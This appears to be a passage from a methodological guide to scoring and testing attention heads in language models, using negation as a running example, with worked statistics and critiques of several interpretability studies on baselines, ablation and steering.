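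The average over all shuffles in this group is 0.425, higher than the comparison tokens' 0.40, because the group includes the three instances of "not". Dividing 0.45 by 0.425 gives 1.06, which understates the matched ratio of 1.125. Taking the p-value from the shuffles and the effect size from the comparison tokens avoids this understatement. In a search over many heads, the same shuffles can supply the permutation maximum described earlier.

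A group that contains only "not" adds no information, since shuffling identical labels changes nothing. Aamir and Bin Adil faced this problem when they looked for a signal that a model was about to abandon a correct answer. They shuffled outcomes only among conversations about the same question, so that differences in question difficulty could not explain the result. Only questions with both outcomes were usable. Their smallest model had 17 of these, and its score of 0.678 fell below the 0.686 cut-off from the shuffles. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 75 usable questions, the cut-off was only 0.574.

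Matching on one property can also force a difference in another. The wording differences mentioned earlier arose because matched conversations about the same question always used different types of objection.

### Regression on several properties

A regression can use tokens that match "not" in some respects but not in others. It needs one row of data for each pair of query and key tokens, with the attention weight and the properties of the key token. A simple form is

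log(weight) = row effect + offset effect + b₁ · punctuation + b₂ · log(frequency) + b₃ · feature

where "punctuation" and "feature" are 1 if the key token has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The number of characters can be a further term, since Gurnee and colleagues found heads that favour longer tokens. The exponential of b₃ estimates how many times as much attention a head gives "not" as it would give an otherwise similar token.

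The logarithm suits attention because a key token's log weight equals its score minus the log of the softmax denominator. The denominator is the same for every key token a given query token attends to, so one row effect per query token absorbs it. If each sentence contributes a single query token, the row effect is a sentence effect.

When the data contain only one key token per sentence, such as the word before the verb, the model cannot include a sentence effect, and the log-odds of the weight is the right quantity to use. In the running example, both methods give an odds ratio of 1.23 if the other nine tokens share the remaining weight evenly. Combining the log-odds of all ten tokens with a sentence effect gives 1.35, because the denominator of each token's odds excludes that token's own weight and so differs between tokens.

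A regression on log weights can give tiny weights too much influence. A change from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as a change from 0.04 to 0.40, although the smaller change hardly affects the head's output. Fitting the softmax formula directly to the weights avoids this.

The offset effect also needs a suitable shape. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) tested how well a simple model could recover grammatical links from a language model's internal state. For negation, the simple model's success fell almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the distance between the two words, but some other relations did not follow this pattern. This supports using log distance for negation, although the study measured internal states rather than single heads. With enough data, it is still safer to estimate a separate effect for each offset.

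Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, provide a published example of this kind of regression. They showed language models eight of the models' own earlier answers, each with a score, and asked for a better one. To find out what drew a head's attention to an answer, they fitted

weight = β₀ + β₁ · score + β₂ · position + β₃ · similarity + error

where similarity compares the answer's content with the query's. They then divided the size of β₁ by the largest of the three coefficients. The result averaged 0.79 to 0.89 for heads they had already identified as tracking scores, compared with 0.27 to 0.35 for all heads.

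These figures are hard to interpret because the size of a coefficient depends on its units, and Kaneko and Baldwin do not mention standardising them. If attention rises by 0.001 for each point of score and by 0.01 for each place in the list, the measure is 0.1. If the same scores ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, the score coefficient would be 0.1 and the measure would be 1, even though the head had not changed.

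More seriously, the answers appeared in ascending order of score, so the regression could separate score from position only through the uneven gaps between scores and the differences between prompts. Kaneko and Baldwin also shuffled the scores, and the heads' correlation with the scores fell to nearly zero. This rules out position as the explanation only if they showed the models shuffled scores but calculated the correlation with the original ones, and their description is unclear on this point. Presenting the answers in random order would have avoided the problem.

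Another option is to remove the effect of position before comparing tokens. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) did this for 67 models and 850 documents. They combined the attention to each token across all of a model's heads, then subtracted the average for tokens in the same part of a document. The remaining attention had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other models, but only 0.02 with the consensus for a different document.

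Some tokens therefore attract attention in nearly every model for reasons other than position. If "not" gets a high score in ten models, the cause may be a property of the word other than negation that affects attention in all ten. The figures combine all heads, so a single head can still behave differently.

### Minimal pairs

Researchers who write their own sentences can match almost everything by changing a single word. "The lawyer did not sign the contract ." becomes "The lawyer did then sign the contract .", which has the same length and the same words in every other position. In the running example, the head gives 0.45 to "not" and 0.40 to "then".

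Pairs also make the comparison more precise. Suppose the standard deviation of the weights across sentences is 0.15. With 100 negated sentences and 100 unrelated ones, the mean difference of 0.05 is about 2.4 standard errors. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same mean difference over 100 pairs is ten standard errors.

Zhou and colleagues built pairs of this kind to study how models answer negated questions. In their example, "not" replaces "indeed" in the prompt "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is". Across 162 questions, each in four phrasings, this change moved the six models' preferences in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. They didn't compare attention to "not" with attention to "indeed", but the same sentences could be used to do so.

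One replacement word is not enough, because "then" has its own frequency, meaning and effect on a head. If the head gives 0.40 to "then", 0.43 to "also" and 0.37 to "just", the average is still 0.40, and "not" is above all three. If "indeed" gets 0.47, the head may respond to emphasis or to words that are unusual in that position. The negation should vary too, as in "never signed" and "later signed", or "No lawyer" and "One lawyer". Both words in a pair must have the same number of tokens. Timkey and Linzen changed some of the sentences they took from an earlier study because of tokenisation problems.

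"Did then sign" is also much less natural than "did not sign", and the unusual phrasing might affect attention. In the first layer, "sign" has the same query vector in both sentences, so any difference in attention comes from the key tokens. In later layers, the vector for "sign" may already contain information about "not", so replacing that word can also change the query and where the head attends.

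### Too few comparison tokens

Natural text contains few good matches for some features. A corpus might have 1,000 sentences with "did not" before a verb but only 12 with another adverb in place of "not". If the attention weights have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for a difference of 0.05 in mean weight runs from about −0.04 to 0.14. Adding 9,000 negated sentences hardly changes the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 comparison sentences. With 200 comparison tokens, the interval would be about 0.03 to 0.07.

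Looser matching provides more comparison tokens, but they differ from the feature tokens in more ways. "Not" is far more common than most adverbs that could replace it. Suppose it is four times as common as the comparison words, and the head's attention to those words rises by 0.02 each time their frequency doubles. The expected weight for a word as common as "not" is then 0.44, and the matched ratio falls from 1.1 to 1.02. This calculation assumes the trend continues beyond the words the researcher could observe.

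### Properties that always occur together

Some properties occur together so regularly that collecting more text doesn't separate them. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (Yang, Getz and Wilcox, 2026) examined function words, such as articles and prepositions, in 186 languages. These words were more common than content words, occurred in a narrower range of grammatical contexts and usually stood at the edge of a phrase (a median of 95%, compared with 58% for content words). A head that favours function words could therefore be responding to any of these properties.

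To separate the effects of these properties, Yang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on altered English. In one version, they moved function words away from phrase edges, producing sequences such as "another dog the in garden". In others, they changed the number of different function words or which ones appeared in a given place. A similar experiment could place "not" at random in the training text, but it would show only what a new model learns from artificial text. A head in an existing model might still have developed for a different reason.

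In some cases the properties are identical by definition. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives an example from heads that attend to a key token fixed at position zero. The distance to that token equals the query token's position in the text, so no regression can separate their effects. The paper relied instead on the finding that most of the variation in these heads' outputs was a linear function of the model's vectors for absolute position.

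### When matching removes too much

A positional head can still help with negation even if its matched ratio is near 1. The head may even have learned to attend to the word before the verb partly because that word is often "not". If so, matching on position also removes this part of the head's relationship to negation, a problem statisticians call over-control.

A baseline matched too closely to the feature tokens can leave nothing to compare them with. In English, a noun directly before a verb is usually its subject, so if the baseline for subjects includes only nouns in that position, most of them will also be subjects. Exceptions such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is blooming" make a test possible, but only for sentences of that type.

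Properties that the feature itself causes are also poor controls. Negating "signed" requires adding "did", so matching on a preceding "did" excludes ordinary positive sentences and leaves mostly emphatic or unusual ones.

The right controls depend on the claim. If the claim is that a head responds to negation itself, the controls should be matched on position, and the running example then gives the claim little support. If the claim is only that the head picks up information from where English usually puts negation, the factor of 4 is part of the finding. Reporting both 4.5 and 1.1 lets readers judge either claim.

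### When 1/n is enough

The uniform baseline is useful as a first screen of all heads, before a researcher has built a set of comparison tokens. The threshold should be low, for example 1.5 times uniform after leaving out attention sinks and rescaling. The researcher can then use the matched comparison to decide among the heads that pass. Even a low threshold can miss a head whose preference for another position hides its preference for "not". If minimal pairs are available, screening with them from the start is better and takes only one more run of the model per sentence.

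A claim that is only about where attention goes does not require matching. For example, more than half of the attention in some of BERT's layers goes to [SEP], and this is true whatever the reason.

The uniform baseline is also valid if the researcher chooses the feature token at random. In an artificial sequence of random words, for example, the researcher can pick the token's position at random, independently of the word there and of the query token.

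## Testing whether the head does what its score suggests

A head can pass every comparison in the previous section and still make no difference to how the model handles negation. The attention weights determine which value vectors the head combines, but not what those vectors contain or how later layers use the result. Suppose two heads both give "not" a weight of 0.45 and similar words 0.05. If the first head's value matrix keeps the information that "not" is a negation and the second's discards it, only the first head can pass that information on. Even the first head may be redundant if another head passes on the same information.

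To test whether a head does what its score suggests, a researcher has to alter the head and observe the effect on the model's behaviour. The usual method is ablation, which disables the head.

### Ablation in a small model and a larger one

Rivière and Trott ablated the heads that attend to the cue in phrases such as "marinated lamb". To measure how well a model separates a word's meanings, they compared its internal vectors for "lamb" in pairs of sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They calculated how much of the variation in human relatedness ratings could be explained by the distances between these vectors. At their best layers, the fully trained Pythia-14M explained 15% of the variation and Pythia-410M explained 52%.

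They disabled a head by setting its query and key matrices to zero. Apart from any bias terms, this makes all the head's scores equal, so it spreads its attention evenly, as in the uniform baseline. "Lamb" still attends to "marinated", but no more than to any other word it can attend to.

Rivière and Trott disabled heads (3,1) and (3,2) in Pythia-14M, separately and together, and used the layer's other two heads, (3,3) and (3,4), as controls. Over the course of training, the model kept a smaller share of its original score with the candidates disabled than with the controls disabled, by 21 percentage points. When they instead reset the matrices to their values after the first training step, the gap was 33 points.

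In Pythia-410M, they chose the six heads that had done best across the attention tests and paired each with a control head from the same layer. Averaged over layers, disabling the candidates removed only 0.1 percentage points more of the explained variation than disabling the controls, about a thirtieth of the effect in the small model. In layer 24, whose vectors matched the human ratings best, there was no difference.

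Based on the attention tests described earlier, we would have expected the opposite, because the larger model's heads followed the cue more reliably than the small model's.

Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model may duplicate each other. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, disabling one changes nothing. This is plausible, but we would also see a small loss if later layers never used the information. Disabling all six heads at once would help distinguish these explanations, since a large joint loss after six tiny individual losses would be evidence of duplication.

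The loss in the small model is clear, but the evidence for it comes from a comparison with only two control heads. The significance tests also treat successive checkpoints of one model as separate observations, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between models. Repeating the ablation in the nine other training runs of Pythia-14M would give a better estimate of that variation.

### Getting the ablation right

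An ablation can fail to isolate the intended head if it is applied at the wrong step. An attention layer concatenates its heads' outputs and multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its output before this multiplication. Huang found existing code that did the zeroing afterwards, which removes an arbitrary slice of the mixture. In GPT-2, the effects measured in the two ways had a correlation of only 0.057 across the 144 heads, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

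Accuracy can also hide the effect of disabling a head. The intact GPT-2 completed 99.5% of Huang's copying sequences correctly, but it gave the right word an average log-probability of −0.83, or a probability of about 0.44. Disabling a head could therefore lower the model's confidence substantially without changing its answers. On arithmetic, the model got nothing right, so accuracy couldn't fall. The log-probability of the right answer shows a loss in both cases.

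Disabling one of Huang's five selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 on this measure for new sequences, enough to cut the probability of the right word by about a third. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads from the same layers had an effect that large, and their average effect was 0.051.

The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. Setting the output to zero may give later layers inputs unlike any in training, in which case the resulting damage is weak evidence of what the head does. The head's average output over many texts is a more natural replacement. Zhou and colleagues instead let each token attend only to itself and the first token. This is a fairly mild change, because the last token in their prompts already gave these two positions 64% to 80% of its attention.

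When Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in this way from some layer onwards, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. All six models tested improved, although the gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best starting layer using the same prompts. Attention in the later layers had been favouring words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A head could therefore attend to a negated phrase but work against the negation, and an attention score would not distinguish it from a head that helps.

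### An ablation study of negation

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that affect how the smallest GPT-2 model handles negation. They wrote 12,000 sentence pairs that differ only in negation. Their score is the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative version minus its log-probability after the negated one, and they count a lower score as better handling of negation.

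To find the heads, they copied each head's output from an affirmative sentence into its negated partner and measured how much the score changed. The most influential heads were mostly in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads worsened the score on new sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", but slightly improved it on xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs. Disabling random heads had almost no effect on either set.

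Al Mofael and colleagues conclude that the heads play a causal role in negation and that the direction of their effect depends on the text. The random controls support the view that these heads matter to the predictions, but an effect that changes sign between two sets of sentences is weak evidence for a particular function. The measure may be part of the problem. A lower score is better only if the target word fits the negated sentence better than the affirmative one, and the two sets may differ in how often it does.

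The study also didn't select heads by their attention to "not", so we can't tell whether choosing heads with a high ratio to uniform attention would have found the same ones.

### Changing the query tokens changes the heads

An attention score depends on which query tokens it averages over. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag tested how much this matters in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. They showed the model strips of six pictures, asked about one picture, and ranked the heads by their attention to it. They then selected the 100 highest-ranked heads, about 9% of the total.

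They repeated this with 12 variants of the score. The query tokens were the last token of the prompt, the question, or the model's answer. The question identified the picture either by its place in the strip or by a description, such as "Find the truck." The pictures were comic panels or photographs. The table shows how many heads two sets shared when only one of these choices changed.

| What changed | Heads shared out of 100 (median) | Range |
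|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Type of picture | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Query tokens | 49 | 36–79 |

Two random sets of this size would share about 9 heads, so even the least similar lists overlap more than chance would predict. Lists from two halves of the data share 96 to 99 heads, but this shows only that the measurement is precise. Someone who checked a list on new data would find it almost perfectly stable, even though averaging over different query tokens would have replaced half of it.

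To test which sets of heads the model needs, Kadir and Sonntag stopped the selected heads from attending to the images, then asked what a photograph showed, with four possible answers. The two sets that came from descriptive questions and the question's own tokens had the largest effects. Blocking their attention lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.116 and 0.126 more than it did for an unrelated photograph. Across 250 random sets from the same layers, the average effect was almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Sets selected by attention from the last token had no clear effect in this model.

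Masking only at the question and answer options had the full effect, while masking only at the last token had none. The information from the image had evidently reached the text before the last token. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that an early layer already marks "amphibian" as negated. In the sentence about the lawyer, a score based on attention from the final full stop could also miss heads that passed the negation to "sign" several layers earlier.

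The amount of attention was a poor guide to which heads the model depends on. Masking the 100 heads that attended most to images in general had no measurable effect. The pattern for query tokens may not hold everywhere. In Qwen3.5-9B, a set of heads based on the last token mattered about as much as the others, though that comparison used only one random set.

### Steering as a test

Kadir and Sonntag also tried steering, which forces heads to attend to a chosen place. They arranged four pictures in a grid, steered each set of heads towards the picture with the right answer, then towards a wrong one, and compared the probability of the right answer in the two cases. Unlike masking, which tests whether the model depends on the heads, steering tests whether someone can control the answer through them.

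None of the 12 sets steered the model significantly better than random sets from the same layers. The set with the largest masking effect scored 0.148, and its random controls averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a study with only one control could have found a set to be much better or much worse than random.

The strength of the steering may explain this. Kadir and Sonntag added 10,000 to the scores of the tokens in the chosen picture and subtracted 10,000 from those in the other pictures, so the head attends to almost nothing but the chosen picture. At a strength of 3, the attention weights of the chosen tokens increase by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, relative to the other image tokens, but the head can still attend to the text. In a small pilot at this strength, the two sets with the largest masking effects scored 0.869 and 0.789, well above all their controls.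 Each had only five random control sets, so the result is a reason to test weaker steering but is not yet reliable.

### The amount of attention and the share that moves

Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, compared two ways of scoring the same attention weights. The models take audio as well as text. Each recording had six speakers, one after another, and the question asked the model to describe what one of them talked about. Das calculated each head's attention from the last token of the prompt to the six segments in two ways:

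- amount: the weight on the segment in question
- selectivity: that weight divided by the head's total weight on all six segments

Suppose one head puts 0.60 of its attention on the audio, including 0.15 on the right segment, and another puts 0.05 on the audio, including 0.045 on the right segment. The first head puts more attention on the right segment, but the second has higher selectivity, with 0.90 of its audio attention on that segment compared with 0.25 for the first. Attention spread evenly over six equally long segments would give a selectivity of 0.17. Selectivity is calculated by dividing by the audio total, which has the same effect as leaving out the sink and all the text and rescaling the remaining attention to sum to 1.

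Das took the top 100 heads from each ranking and steered them towards one speaker at a time. The table shows how often the model then described that speaker.

| Model | Heads the rankings share | Top heads by selectivity | Top heads by amount | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% | 6.0% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% | 17.0% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% | 25.0% (average of ten sets) |

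In Ultravox, the rankings share even fewer heads than the roughly 10 out of 100 that two random sets would share. Ranking by amount still beat a random set in both other audio models and in three tests on models that take images, although one of those five results was barely above chance and each comparison used only one random set.

In Ultravox, steering the heads with the highest amount gave 1.7%, worse than the 8.0% without steering, and 69.7% of the model's descriptions matched none of the speakers. These heads are in layer 6 on average, while the selective heads and the random controls are around layer 23. Steering early heads may be more disruptive whatever their attention scores. Das therefore doesn't attribute the failure to the ranking, and settling the question would require steering random sets of heads from the early layers. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors,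 as described earlier, raised the 1.7% to at most 20.3%.

Strong steering also took attention from outside the speakers' segments. At a strength of 5, which was enough for nearly the full effect in Ultravox, only 17% of the attention gained by the chosen segment came from the other segments. The rest came almost equally from the prompt text and the attention sink. The results show that these heads can control the answer, but not that the model normally chooses a speaker this way.

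The selective heads in Ultravox beat all ten random sets, the best of which reached 66.3%. This differs from what Kadir and Sonntag found. Steering strength can't fully explain the difference, because Das's heads worked equally well at strengths of 5 and 10,000. The models and tasks also differed, so a steering result from one model may not carry over to another.

### Scoring what the head writes

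A score can also measure a head's output directly, including its direction. As described earlier, a token with weight α adds αf(x) to the model's internal state. If u is the direction that raises the score of the right answer, the token's direct contribution to that answer is

α f(x) · u

Two vectors of the same length can have opposite effects here, one raising the answer's score and the other lowering it.

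*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads by a score of this kind and tests the ranking on a retrieval task in which the question and the relevant passage share few words. Replacing the outputs of the 50 highest-ranked heads with their averages brought performance close to zero in most models. In most models, replacing the heads ranked highest by this score also did more damage than replacing those ranked highest by attention alone.

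Removing heads that push towards the answer would arguably make the answer less likely in any case. As a check, the study also disabled the lowest-ranked heads, whose contributions were large in absolute terms. This did about as little harm as disabling random heads, so a large contribution alone doesn't explain the damage.

Outputs are also useful for finding heads that do nothing. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores in 14 models. Some scores use only attention weights, such as the average weight on the first token, and others use the length of the value vectors or of the head's output. Six are relative versions, which divide a head's score by the average for its layer. For each input, the researchers set the outputs of the apparently inactive heads to zero and tested the model on MMLU, the general-knowledge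 test.

With the first-token score, they could disable 4.6% of heads on average before accuracy fell by more than 1%. With the best of the other scores for each model, they could disable 12.2%. This comparison slightly favours the alternatives, because it uses the best of eleven for each model. But one alternative, the relative length of the head's output, was among the three best scores in 13 of the 14 models. In one OLMo-2 model, the figures were 1.5% and 19.5%.

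Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that the first-token score needed a different threshold on each dataset. To select 15% of the heads in an OLMo-2 model, they had to set it at 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. The threshold for output length stayed between 0.435 and 0.473. They interpret this as instability in the first-token score, but text length could explain much of the variation. In their main set-up, the MMLU and WinoGrande prompts contained five worked examples and the PIQA prompts contained none, and even a head with uniform attention gives the first token more weight in a short text.

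For a supposed negation head, the length of the output vector is a quick check before any ablation. If the output is tiny compared with that of the rest of the layer whenever the sentence contains "not", the head is unlikely to matter in those sentences, whatever the ratio of its attention to the uniform baseline.

### What narrow sentence sets miss

A score from negated sentences measures how often a head attends to "not" when "not" is present, but not how often the head's strong attention falls on a negation. Suppose a head gives some earlier word a weight of at least 0.45 on 10,000 occasions in ordinary text, and the word is a negation on 150 of them. Negation then accounts for 1.5% of the head's strong attention, even if the head attends to every "not".

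Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on general text. The work on line breaks had already shown that one of these heads attends from one line break to the previous one and helps measure the width of a line. On general text, the same head also attends between parts of years and long words. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

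The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the behaviours are probably distinct rather than one that looks different in different texts. A researcher who tested only sentences about history could have concluded that the head detects years, and that label would have held up on any number of new history sentences. But it would have been slightly wrong, because the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

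The same could happen with negation, because a head that connects the pieces of split words would also connect the pieces of a split "didn't".

Another head in the study shows that the token a head attends to may not be what matters. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was not. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. But in ordinary text, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87.

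The text was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian organisation and written information about Zambia at the position of "a", and the later head was responding to that information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The median weight for the 51 other African countries they tried was 0.27, so the mismatch between the countries mattered but wasn't the only influence.

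No baseline for the word "a" could have revealed this, because the relevant information didn't come from the word itself. Beyond the first layer, a head may similarly attend to "not" because an earlier head stored information about the lawyer there. High attention to the feature tokens is therefore easier to interpret in the first layer than in later ones.

A narrow test can also make a head's function look narrower than it is. A third head seemed to pick out the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in general text were multiple-choice questions. It seems to locate whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat. Luger and colleagues are not certain that this is a single function, since they checked only a handful of examples in detail.

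### Controls for an ablation

Random heads are the basic control for an ablation, and they should come from the same layers as the candidates, because some layers are more sensitive than others. One random set is not enough, because it doesn't show how much results vary between sets. Das drew five random sets of 29 heads from the same layers of Ultravox, and steering success ranged from 0.8% to 65.0%. In Qwen2-Audio, five sets of 34 heads all fell between 13.3% and 15.8%.

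Testing more sentences makes the result for each set of heads more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which heads are in the set. An interval that reflects only the choice of sentences will therefore be too narrow, which is why Das gives none for comparisons with random sets.

Having few possible controls can limit how low the p-value goes. In a layer of 12 heads, a single candidate has only 11 possible controls, so even if its effect is larger than all of theirs, the p-value can't be lower than 1/12, or 0.083. In that case, it makes more sense to report the effects of all 11 controls and show where the candidate falls among them. With five candidates in five different layers of this size, there are 11⁵, or 161,051, matched sets to draw from.

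The next control is to test whether disabling the head also affects other tasks. Suppose disabling a head lowers the log-probability of the right continuation by 0.40 in negated sentences and by 0.35 in the same sentences with "indeed" in place of "not". The head matters, but only 0.05 of the effect is specific to negation. A previous-token head could easily produce this pattern. The researcher should calculate the same difference for the random sets, since any damage to the model might hurt negated sentences a little more if they are harder. Huang's five heads failed a similar test in GPT-2, which compared the copying task with arithmetic, but the heads selected in the smaller DistilGPT2 passed it.

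The last check uses general text. The researcher collects the cases in which the head puts a large weight on any token other than a sink, and reads a random sample of them as well as the most extreme ones. The researcher then disables the head on the same text to see which predictions get worse. If most of the damage occurs after negations, the label is good. If it occurs mainly inside long words and dates, the head has some other function, and attention to "not" is a small part of it.
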